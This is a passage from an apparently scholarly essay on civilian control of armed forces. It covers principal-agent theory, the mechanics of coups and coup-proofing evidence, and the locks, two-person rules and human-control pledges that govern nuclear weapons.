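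Dismissals also deter shirking only if officers are dismissed for shirking, and the senior officers whom the Trump administration dismissed in February 2025 apparently were not. Maurer (2026), in *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, accepts that the president had the authority to dismiss them, but notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not cite battlefield failure, misconduct or even a loss of confidence in their leadership. In Maurer's account, they were dismissed because they were holdovers from the previous administration who had taken public positions on diversity. Such dismissals may frighten officers and still give them less reason to work. Suppose the general in the worked example has a 30 per cent chance of losing his post whatever he does. Working can then save his post only in the other 70 per cent of cases, so the expected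 penalty he can avoid by working falls from 12.5 to 8.75, which is less than the 10 he gains by shirking.

### The price of punishing a popular general

Wood uses a distinction from the economist Gordon Tullock, who divided subordinates into courtiers and barons. A courtier has only what his master gives him, while a baron has wealth, charisma or expertise of his own. The Joint Chiefs resemble barons, even though the president appoints them, because decades of specialised knowledge make them hard to replace and voters like the military. Quarrelling with them uses up a president's political capital, and Wood says this has ended several attempts to reform the Defense Department.

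Civilians sometimes defer to officers without arguing. In *Principals with Agency*, Friend and Weiner (2022) studied disputes over special operations, cyber operations and nuclear forces, and found that officers' better information does not fully explain why civilians defer to them. In *Erosion by Deference* (2021), Polina Beliakova identifies three other motives: raising the president's approval, avoiding responsibility, and getting the military to cooperate. Her article opens with Donald Trump's press secretary calling it "highly inappropriate" to get into a debate with a four-star Marine general.

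All this is consistent with Feaver's model, in which punishment is already uncertain. But it undermines the hope that better oversight alone will keep officers in line. If an inspector general doubles the rate of detection but the president is afraid to act on the reports, officers are no more likely to be punished.

Officers can also turn to one principal for protection from another. For simplicity, Feaver treats the government as a single principal, but American officers answer to both the president and Congress. The Senate confirms the Joint Chiefs, and the law lets them speak to Congress directly, so one branch may reward conduct that the other would punish. A second principal can give an agent more freedom, as is usually predicted, but it can also constrain the agent further. Harnly's *More Isn't Always Better* examined three cases involving the Air Force and found mixed results. When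 Congress lifted the ban on women flying in combat, it adopted the policy the Air Force wanted. But when the Air Force and the president wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft, Congress overruled them both.

### What civilians can't measure

No one can directly observe how likely a president is to punish a general, or how far their preferences differ. Even knowledgeable readers disagree about monitoring, which should be the easiest of the three to observe. Owens reports Feaver's finding that civilians monitored the military intrusively in the 1990s, but a few paragraphs later writes that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. Intrusive monitoring with little fear of punishment produces shirking, and so does light monitoring with a strong fear of punishment, but the two call for opposite remedies.

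If an analyst infers from officers' obedience that they expected punishment, the reasoning is circular and the theory will fit every case. Feaver partly avoids this by pointing to events that should have changed officers' expectations, such as MacArthur's dismissal in 1951, though he relies on that single event to explain a great deal of later behaviour.

Civilians have similar trouble judging results. Wood repeats Tullock's calculation for a hierarchy of ten levels in which each level carries out 90 per cent of the orders it receives. Only 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, of what the leader wants is carried out at the bottom. A president who sees an order fail therefore can't easily tell whether the general shirked or the order got lost among hundreds of thousands of people. Wars are also too rare to test peacetime planning, and the Joint Chiefs have refused to show defense secretaries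 the logs of their internal deliberations.

Civilians can judge military advice better when they can compare it with other advice. Franklin Roosevelt learned how little staff work lay behind his own chiefs' plans only when he saw British plans during the Second World War. Wood concludes that the American services should compete for the same tasks, so that civilians can judge each against the others. But one of his examples shows that competition can also reward officers who tell civilians what they want to hear. When the Joint Chiefs recommended sending another 90,000 servicemen to Vietnam, the head of the Marine Corps disagreed and offered Lyndon Johnson a plan for 5,000 Marines. Johnson, who wanted a small commitment for electoral reasons, accepted it.

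Better technology changes what civilians find hard to monitor. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, which extends the agency model, compares limited uses of force from different technological eras. It argues that as civilians see more of an operation and officers lose autonomy in running it, bargaining shifts towards the resources the president will commit. A live video feed can show a president what the troops are doing, but not whether the general asked for twice as many troops as he needed.

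### Principled agents

Donnithorne, an Air Force officer, accepts much of Feaver's account but offers a rival to it. *Culture Wars* (2013) objects that most scholars treat the military as one actor, although each service has its own interests. His later article, *Principled Agents*, argues that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps interpret ambiguous policies through their own cultures, so an officer may depart from what the president meant while sincerely believing that he is carrying it out.

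Donnithorne also distinguishes giving advice from carrying out a decision. While advising, officers bargain over what he calls "implementation slack", meaning how much freedom they will have later and how closely civilians will watch. So officers may have helped negotiate the monitoring in Feaver's first move, which is supposed to restrain them. Donnithorne adds that some policies are unclear or impossible, and that it is unfair to accuse an officer of shirking for failing to do the impossible.

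The Air Force's plan to bomb the Soviet Union fits either account. Wood sees a service putting its own preference ahead of its principal's. Donnithorne could see airmen who had learned throughout their careers that strategic bombing wins wars, and who interpreted their orders accordingly. A credible threat of punishment should have changed the plan if the airmen were shirking, whereas a clearer order would have done more if they misunderstood what civilians wanted.

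Agency theorists reply that their model can include culture. Feaver treats honour as one of the things officers want, and service culture can likewise widen or narrow the gap between officers' preferences and civilians'. Where there is a gap, monitoring and punishment still matter. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, a review of Donnithorne's 2018 book, the Army strategist Jim Golby adds that senior officers sometimes do want to avoid missions they consider unwise, so their compliance is still in question. He also notes that officers who act on principle may still act badly, because their service's principles may not suit the problem. He finds that Donnithorne never reconciles Feaver's self-interested agents with his own culturally formed ones, and that Donnithorne's two historical cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

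The answer is fair, but if any motive counts as a preference, no motive can refute the theory, and it becomes as hard to disprove as Huntington's claim that officers who disobey have stopped being professionals. The prediction that behaviour changes when detection or punishment changes is still testable. Where officers behave the same way despite such a change, the cause is something in their preferences that Feaver names but does not explain.

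### Consent to punishment

Feaver also concedes that the power to punish an army "rests on a normative foundation", the military's willingness to accept punishment. Truman could fire MacArthur only because MacArthur and his troops accepted it. In other countries, attempts to punish officers have set off coups. Feaver therefore limits his theory to countries like the United States, where the military already accepts that civilians may punish it. His theory thus still depends on a good part of the professional ethic he set out to replace. Fear of punishment can explain why officers don't stall on orders, but only where something else already keeps them from resisting punishment.

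*Agency Theory* disputes this limit, arguing that punishment can come from outside the country. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup, citing its members' rejection of military takeovers. Regional bodies can also exclude an offending army from joint forces, training and foreign military colleges. A weak government can therefore call on stronger neighbours, but they are often unwilling to intervene. After officers seized power in Mauritania in 2005, the African Union revoked the country's membership, but the coup was not reversed.

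## The view that armies obey when no single part can seize power

A government that doubts its officers' ethic and isn't sure they would accept punishment can still arrange its forces so that nobody commands enough of them to take over. On this view, officers obey because they expect a coup to fail. How to make a coup fail depends on how coups succeed, and they usually succeed with very little fighting.

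### How a coup works

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote that coup plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to cut the government off from the rest. The rest of the state is much larger than the plot and could usually crush it, so it is puzzling that it so often gives way.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. *Seizing Power* (Singh 2014) treats a coup as what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what he expects the others to do. Singh rejects the ideas that a coup is a small battle, which the better fighters win, or a kind of election, in which each officer backs the side he agrees with.

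Most of the Ghanaian officers Naunihal Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with the side they took in a coup, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a historian's review of Singh's book. They wanted to be on the winning side, and they felt responsible for their soldiers. Singh adds that officers dread starting a civil war, in the interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox 2022). Some officers say they backed the side that was beginning to win even though they preferred the other one.

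Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an officer gains 10 by joining a coup that wins, loses 20 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by standing aside. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he joins when

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. But *p* depends mostly on what the other officers do, and they are making the same calculation about him. If all of them expect the others to join, they all join, even if most of them like the government. If all of them expect the others to stay out, nobody joins, even if most of them hate it. An unpopular plot can therefore succeed and a popular one can fail.

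This helps explain why coups seldom kill many people, since the losers tend to surrender or flee once they see that they are losing. It also helps explain why coups come in series. A recent success makes officers think the next attempt will probably succeed. In Burkina Faso, officers overthrew the president in January 2022, and other officers overthrew his replacement eight months later.

Plotters who already belong to the government have a large advantage. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compiles 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. It separates those led by political insiders, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of juntas, from those led by other officers. Insiders succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and outsiders in 29 per cent. The distinction depends on political position, not rank, so Gamal Abdel Nasser,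 a colonel, led an outsiders' coup in Egypt in 1952 and an insiders' coup in 1954.

Singh found a similar pattern by rank, with senior officers' coups succeeding more often. He thinks this is because others believe senior officers when they announce that the outcome is settled. In a review of the book, also titled *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) objects that senior officers may simply command more force. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because a service chief has both credibility and troops.

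### Why plotters seize the radio station

If officers join the side they expect to win, plotters have to change what officers expect, and a national broadcaster reaches all of them at once. Singh calls this "making a fact". On his account, plotters should announce that the government has fallen and that the rest of the army agrees, rather than explain why it deserved to fall. The announcement may be false at first but soon become true if officers believe it and join the plotters.

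In August 1991, opponents of the Soviet government, led by Boris Yeltsin, used the same method against coup plotters who had far more force. They spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and lost.

Orbach thinks Singh's emphasis on broadcasting is dated. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station and announced their victory, as Singh would have advised. But they had failed to kill President Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. The coup's failure weakens Singh's advice to plotters more than his theory, since Erdoğan's call also changed what officers expected.

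Orbach also objects to Singh's claim that ideology matters little. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assumed, as their opponents did, that soldiers would not follow them while he was alive. When the radio announced that he had survived, even some of the plot's supporters deserted it. This case is consistent with the coordination theory, because officers were still predicting what others would do, and they based their predictions on Nazi ideology.

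Japan's failed coup of February 1936 is harder for the theory to explain. Junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, and several senior generals sympathised. The emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Officers who had favoured the coup gave up, at least partly because they regarded his authority as divine.

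The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a similar problem about Ghana in 1967, where plotters controlled the message but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. So expectations seem to explain the behavior of the undecided majority better than that of committed officers. Rulers who divide their forces are trying to ensure that at least some officers are committed.

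### Forces outside the army's command

The most common way to prevent any single part of the military from seizing power is counterbalancing, which means keeping other armed forces that could resist the regular military and are outside its chain of command. These may be presidential guards, militarised police or militias, and they report to an interior ministry or directly to the ruler.

Arab governments had good reason to guard against coups. Quinlivan counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful, and Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone. Hafez al-Asad then ruled Syria from 1970 until his death in 2000, and Saddam Hussein was president of Iraq from 1979 until the American invasion of 2003. Quinlivan studied these two regimes and Saudi Arabia's. All three gave crucial posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties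 to the ruler, and built a second army and several security agencies that watched the first army and one another. They also encouraged technical expertise in the regular army and paid for all these measures.

A ruler seldom has enough people he trusts to fill a whole army. Asad relied on the Alawites, a religious minority that made up 12 per cent of Syrians. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered about 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, and Northern Ireland needed about 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 during its internal conflict. The Alawites could therefore just about have policed Syria, but not supplied a large army as well.

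Saddam's tribe was only about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply the 10,000 lower-ranking troops of one division, even if every man in his twenties and thirties joins. A ruler who needs a large army must recruit people he doesn't trust, but he can put the people he does trust in a smaller force near the palace. Iraq's Republican Guard and Saudi Arabia's National Guard both started as forces of this kind.

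De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, distinguishes two ways such a force could stop a coup. It could make plotting harder, because the commanders of separate forces seldom meet and would attract suspicion if they did. It could also give some soldiers a reason to fight the plotters. Members of a presidential guard, for example, know that a new ruler will probably disband them, because they protected the old ruler and might help him return.

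Another example with invented numbers shows why the second mechanism could be powerful. Suppose a coup has an 80 per cent chance of success if the guard stands aside and a 40 per cent chance if it fights. If the coup succeeds, the guard's commander loses his unit, which he values at 15, and the new rulers impose a further penalty of 10 on anyone who resisted them. His expected loss is 0.8 × 15 = 12 if he stands aside and 0.4 × 25 = 10 if he fights, so he fights. An infantry officer whose regiment would survive the coup stands aside, because he loses nothing by doing so and would risk the penalty by fighting.

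The commander's decision also affects officers who have no stake in the guard. If they know he will fight, they put the coup's chance of success at 40 per cent, and they would join only if it were at least two thirds.

A guard protects the ruler only if its members expect to do worse under anyone else. In July 2023 the commander of Niger's presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained the president and took his place. A month later the head of Gabon's Republican Guard, Brice Oligui Nguema, did much the same. A guard strong enough to defeat the army near the palace may also be strong enough to take the palace. Dividing a task among several AI agents raises the same question of whether the agents have different interests.

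### Commissars, rotation and the National Guard

Unlike counterbalancing, which divides force between organisations, split command divides control within one, so that no officer can use its force alone. The Red Army did this from 1918 by attaching political commissars to its commanders, many of whom had served the tsar, and requiring a commissar's signature on their orders.

China adapted the Soviet model and still uses it. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper on the People's Liberation Army, explains how it works. From the company upwards, every unit has a commander, who runs operations, and a political officer, also a soldier, who has equal authority. The unit's party committee votes on major decisions, with the political officer as secretary and the commander as his deputy. The political officer answers to his counterpart at the next level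 up and reports on the commander's loyalty. The commander can recommend a promotion, but the political officer and the committee have to approve it.

A Chinese brigade commander who wanted to march on the capital would therefore have to win over or arrest a colleague of equal authority who reports to somebody else. He would also find it hard to sound out his own officers, since any of them could tell that colleague. The US Army paper notes that the need for agreement can delay decisions when events move fast, and that quarrels between the two officers can weaken a unit. To limit the delay, either officer may act alone in an emergency, and the committee reviews the decision afterwards. That exception would especially help a plotter, because a coup may be over before the committee meets.

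It is hard to say how much commissars contribute to civilian control. The US Army paper looks for weaknesses to exploit and doesn't test whether the system prevents coups. No general has overthrown the Chinese Communist Party, but Singh points out that coups rarely succeed in any consolidated autocracy, perhaps because such states are good at catching plotters or have more legitimacy than their critics allow. Dividing control inside a brigade also does little against people who control both chains of command. The plotters in the Soviet coup of 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, who ran the separate forces.

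Rotating officers is a simpler method. If a government moves its officers every year or two, they have less time to find out which colleagues they could trust with a plot, and soldiers have less time to become attached to one general, as Sulla's soldiers did. The effect of rotation is hard to isolate. Baturo and Olar, who study how autocrats manage their officials, note that researchers may count purges and ordinary reshuffles together, although being dismissed is quite different from being moved to another post.

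In the United States, governors normally command the National Guard in their own states, but the president can call the same units into federal service. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used his Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower removed the Guard from Faubus's command by calling it into federal service, and sent paratroopers to escort the students in. In June 2025 President Donald Trump took control of Guard units in California over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections.

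This division is weaker than the Chinese one because the governor and the president don't have to agree before the Guard acts. Only one of them commands a given unit at a time, and the president can take over from the governor. The Guard gives states a force that a president doesn't ordinarily command, but whether they can keep it from a determined president depends mainly on whether courts limit his power to call it up.

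### What happens to rulers who divide their forces

De Bruin collected data on 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Coups against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed. Military strength was only weakly linked to counterbalancing and to the success of coups, which suggests that the result does not just reflect weak armies.

She also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve failed and four successful, to find out which of her two mechanisms was at work. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her later book, the prospect of resistance mattered much more than difficulty in coordinating. This fits Singh's view that undecided officers watch for signs of who will win, because a guard that starts shooting is a very visible sign.

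But attempts against these rulers were no rarer, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. At first sight this is strange, since plotters can see the guard and ought to be put off by it. De Bruin's explanation is that the regular army resents the new force. The earlier numbers show how resentment could cancel the deterrent. Suppose officers think the ruler means to replace them, so that standing aside is now worth −10 to them rather than 0. They will join a coup when

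10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > −10,

which is true once *p* passes one third. The guard has cut the coup's chances to 40 per cent, but these officers will take the risk. The ruler then faces as many attempts as before and survives more of them.

The type of force seems to matter. When De Bruin divided her data by type, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no clear effect. Her comparison of four countries only partly fits this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba stayed in power after creating paramilitary police, and Modibo Keïta in Mali was overthrown after creating a militia. But Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana was overthrown after creating a presidential guard, which looks fairly safe in the larger data.

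Counterbalancing also makes a coup more likely to turn into a civil war, because it leaves both sides armed and gives one of them a reason not to surrender. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but a ruler who builds a guard accepts a higher risk of one for a better chance of staying in power. De Bruin told Hamilton College in 2020 that rulers continue to counterbalance even though it can reduce their armies' fighting power.

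By contrast, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) argued in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* that dividing the military lowers the risk of a coup until a country has about two equally strong military organisations, and that further division raises it again. Data for 1975 to 1999 supported this for coup attempts but not for whether those attempts succeeded.

A count of a country's armed forces should take their relative sizes into account. A standard method is to divide 1 by the sum of the forces' squared shares of the troops. An army with 80 per cent of the troops and a guard with 20 per cent count as 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5 forces, and two forces count as 2 only if they are the same size. On this measure, a ruler with a large army and a small guard is still on the part of the curve where strengthening the guard reduces the risk of a coup attempt.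 A ruler who keeps adding forces of similar size would eventually pass the turning point.

*Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell, 2012) found no significant link between the number of ground forces and either coup attempts or their outcomes. But countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempts, and a smaller share of them succeeded. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) reviews these disagreements and suggests that each study measures only part of what rulers do. Ülgül and Demir similarly think that civilians in Turkey need several measures at once to keep ambitious officers out of politics.

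Jin therefore treats coup-proofing as a hidden quantity and estimates it from sixteen signs, in the way that an examiner estimates ability from answers to questions. The signs include a presidential guard, a military unit near the capital outside the army's command, civilian ministers, purges of officers and cuts in military spending. The chance of seeing any one of them is

Pr(sign present) = e<sup>α(Θ + β)</sup> / (1 + e<sup>α(Θ + β)</sup>),

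where Θ is how coup-proofed the country is that year, β is how easy the measure is to adopt, and α is how sharply it separates heavily coup-proofed countries from the others. Military counterweights near the capital turned out to be rare and to separate countries well. Militarised police were common even where rulers did little else.

Jin applied this to 76 countries from 1965 to 2005, leaving out long-established democracies. The scale runs from about −1.8 to 1.9. In the simplest model, a country one point higher had odds of a coup attempt about a third lower. Successful coups were also rarer in countries with higher scores, but only the result for attempts remained after Jin controlled for democracy and income.

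| Study | Coverage | Are attempts rarer? | Is success rarer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Number of ground forces | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Powell | Paramilitary forces | Yes | Yes |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division of the military, 1975–1999 | Yes, up to about two equal forces | Not supported |
| De Bruin | Counterweights in 110 countries, 1960–2010 | No, and new forces raise the odds | Yes |
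| Jin | Sixteen signs in 76 countries, 1965–2005 | Yes | Not after controls |

De Bruin and Jin nearly contradict each other, but Jin's finding is weaker than it looks. Jin assumes that a good measure of coup-proofing should predict fewer coups and uses the finding as evidence that the measure is good, so the finding can't also be an independent test of whether coup-proofing works. The measure also gives a country a lower score when officers hold cabinet posts, as they usually do after a military takeover. Some countries may therefore score low because they have had coups, though Jin controls for the time since the last attempt.

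De Bruin's measure fits the question better because it counts forces that could fight the army. But Gutmann, an economist who reviewed her book, wanted to see how much her result on coup success depends on how she measures counterbalancing. He, Gassebner and others ran a broader test of 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Slow growth, previous coups and other political violence stood out. Gutmann says the work left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

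### Which rulers divide their forces, and when

A ruler who has heard rumours of a plot has more reason to create a new guard, and he is also more likely to face a coup. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule this out as the reason coup attempts follow the creation of new forces.

The distortion could be large. Suppose that half of 200 rulers are in danger, and that a guard cuts the yearly risk of an attempt by a fifth, from 10 per cent to 8 for rulers in danger and from 5 per cent to 4 for the safer ones. If 80 of the endangered rulers and 20 of the safer ones build guards, the yearly rate of attempts is 7.2 per cent among rulers with guards and 6 per cent among those without. Guards would then look harmful even though they lower the risk for every ruler who has one.

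That assumes frightened rulers act first, which may be wrong. Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues that a dictator purges his officers when they are least able to stop him. This includes the period just after a coup, whether it failed or brought him to power, because the people who might remove him are temporarily less able to coordinate. Koga tested this with data on military purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003 and found strong support. Koga, now publishing as Sudduth, returned to the timing of purges in *Strategic logic of elite purges in dictatorships* (2016). Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, treat purges after coups as an established pattern and ask which officers the new dictator purges.

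If rulers also build guards when they are safe, the error goes the other way. Suppose 80 of the safe rulers and 20 of the endangered ones have guards. The rate of attempts is then 4.8 per cent among rulers with guards and 9 per cent among the rest, so a measure that cuts the risk by a fifth appears to cut it nearly in half. But Koga's data cover purges, and rulers may build guards at different times. A purge removes an officer at once, whereas a new force takes time to train, which gives the army time to react.

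De Bruin's finding about success also has a selection problem, because plotters choose when to strike. If a guard deters badly prepared plots, the attempts that go ahead will be better prepared than average, and the figures will understate the guard's effectiveness. If resentment of the guard provokes rash attempts that would have failed anyway, the figures will overstate it. Her case studies help because they show what soldiers did once a coup had begun. Where a guard fought and the coup collapsed, the ruler had reason to value the guard, even if creating it had helped provoke the plot.

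## The view that the most dangerous weapons should be locked against their holders

A coup needs the cooperation, or at least the inaction, of thousands of people, so rulers can protect themselves by dividing the army. But a bomber crew that decided to destroy a city with a nuclear weapon would not have to persuade anyone outside the aircraft, and no presidential guard could undo the result. Fear of punishment would do little to stop a crew that had lost its mind or wrongly believed that a war had begun. Governments have therefore been less willing to rely on the character of the people who hold nuclear weapons, and several have made the weapons hard to use without someone else's permission.

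### Always and never

A government with nuclear weapons wants them always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, since an enemy who thought a surprise attack could prevent retaliation might try one. It also wants them never to go off by accident or without authorization. In *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver (1992) called this the always/never problem. The two aims are in tension, as an article in War on the Rocks explains. Most safeguards against unauthorized use can also prevent or delay authorized use.

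The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that the American commands in charge of nuclear weapons "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Politicians expected them to be ready to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at any moment, and never to do so without an order.

It is hard to prevent unauthorised use of a weapon while also ensuring that valid orders are carried out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer has a 0.1 per cent chance of trying to use his weapon without an order, and a 5 per cent chance of failing to carry out a valid order because he is dead, cut off or unwilling. If the government adds a second officer, it can require both to act or let either act alone.

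| Who can use the weapon | Chance of unauthorised use | Chance that a valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 0.1% | 5% |
| Two officers, both needed | 0.0001% | 9.75% |
| Two officers, either enough | 0.2% | 0.25% |

Requiring both officers to act makes unauthorised use a thousand times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. Letting either officer act alone has the opposite effect. The calculation assumes that the officers' failures are independent. This makes the second row look better than it should, because two officers who believe the same false message will both act on it.

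### What each control takes from the holder

The United States first controlled its nuclear weapons by keeping them out of the military's possession. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, so the Air Force had bombers and trained crews but no nuclear bombs. This went further than the separation Weber described, in which modern commanders hold weapons they do not own. When the military asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused, telling his defense secretary that he didn't want some dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

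Fear of a surprise attack ended civilian custody, because bombs in the commission's stores might not reach the bombers in time. Truman released a few to the Air Force during the Korean War, and by the end of the 1950s the military held most of the stockpile.

Commanders who had the weapons still lacked the authority to use them. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* of 1956 left that decision to the president but allowed him to give some authorisation in advance. Dwight Eisenhower did so, as the National Security Archive, a private research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, showed in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). It reports that he started in the mid-1950s with the air defence of American territory. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions that let his top commanders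 respond to an attack, such as a Soviet missile strike on the United States, if there was no time or no way to consult him.

These instructions had conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* went to the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. One part applied only if procedures approved by the president confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and the commander could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs. The government still keeps secret what the commander could then do. Advance authorisation is close to the last row of the table. It makes retaliation more certain by letting more people order it, but each of them might misjudge whether the conditions hold.

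Coded locks, which American officials call permissive action links, prevent the holder of a weapon from using it until someone else gives him a code. They came out of worries about the nuclear weapons that the United States had placed with allied forces in Europe. After a congressional committee reported on these weapons, John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more until there were plans to install locks. According to the National Security Archive, the locks were meant to prevent "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

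The second danger applied to Americans as much as to allies. In June 1962 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of US forces. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the lock programme one of the country's most urgent.

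The Joint Chiefs had resisted the locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough given the need to use them quickly. To placate the military, the word "prescribed" in the locks' name was changed to "permissive", which sounded less restrictive. The Navy kept its weapons free of these locks for decades. It had some good reasons, since a submarine at sea is hard to reach by radio and its weapons are even harder to steal.

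The chiefs were right that a lock can delay a launch. But they were comparing locked weapons in Europe with unlocked ones there, and Kennedy was not willing to keep sending unlocked weapons. Because the locks allowed deployments to resume, they probably added to readiness in that respect, even though the risk of delay reduced it.

The two-person rule removes a weapon holder's ability to act alone. In the United States, nobody may have access to a nuclear weapon without a second authorised person present who knows the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. Launching a land-based missile also takes more than one officer. The rule is a small-scale form of split command. Unlike China's political officers, who report to a separate chain of command, the two people usually belong to the same unit and have had the same training. The rule therefore protects well against one person's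 breakdown or treachery, but less well against a mistake both would make.

### Whoever holds the codes

Locking a weapon moves the power to use it to whoever holds the codes. If a general holds them, the lock protects the government from his subordinates but not from him. Technical permissions for AI agents likewise leave power with whoever can grant them.

Locks are awkward to combine with advance authorisation. Suppose a president lets a commander retaliate if the capital is destroyed. If the unlock codes are only in the capital, the authorisation is useless. If the commander has his own copy, he can also use it before the capital is destroyed, and only his ethic and his fear of punishment will stop him.

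Britain has largely accepted that risk. Its missile submarines can fire without a code from shore, and each new prime minister writes a letter telling their commanders what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. The letter is useful only if the commander leaves it sealed until then and follows it afterwards. Britain relies on Huntington's professional ethic for its most destructive weapons, although it also requires several crew members to cooperate in a launch. No British commander has fired one of these missiles without authority, but the same is true of American commanders, so we can't tell from the record whether locks are necessary.

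### An authorised order

Locks and second officers establish that an order is genuine, but they don't stop a genuine order that is foolish. In the United States, the president alone can give such an order. An essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks why there is so much anxiety about nuclear weapons when civilian control of them is so absolute. I think people are anxious because civilian control usually means control by institutions that check one another, and here it means control by one civilian. The president can consult advisers but needs nobody's consent, while even a junior missile officer has to work under the two-person rule.

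The usual defence of sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, which might leave the president only minutes to decide, and if a second official had to consent, an enemy would have one more person to kill or cut off. This is a decent argument for retaliation but a much weaker one for a first strike, when the president would normally have time to consult. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu therefore proposed a law that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war. Critics reply that a president might need to strike first quickly, for example if an enemy were visibly preparing to launch, and that allies who rely on American protection might begin to doubt that protection.

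Nuclear states differ, at least on paper, in who can order a nuclear strike. France and Britain, like the United States, leave the decision to one elected leader. India's published doctrine gives it to a political council under the prime minister. Pakistan has a National Command Authority in which ministers sit with the heads of the armed forces, though outsiders generally think the army has the most influence. In Russia the president decides, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have communications briefcases, and it is unclear whether he could launch without the other two. North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un complete command, and also provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers him or the command system.

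A committee gives some protection against one reckless leader, but it takes longer to decide. India can accept this delay more easily than the United States because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and does not plan to launch within minutes of a warning. No leader has ordered a real launch under any of these rules, so it is hard to know how much they would matter in a crisis.

Anyone who refuses to rely on a leader's judgement can only hope that someone lower down will not carry out the order, but these systems train people to carry orders out.

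### Human control of nuclear use since 2024

For decades, governments worked to ensure that no one person could use a nuclear weapon alone, and they now also promise that no machine will. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet reviewed in July 2026, lists similar statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. The US Congress has also made it policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

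The promises differ in how much they cover. The Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision itself. Software could interpret the radar data as an attack and draw up the possible responses without breaking the promise, as long as a person chose the response. Britain, France and the United States went further in 2022, when they promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that it would keep a human in the loop for both.

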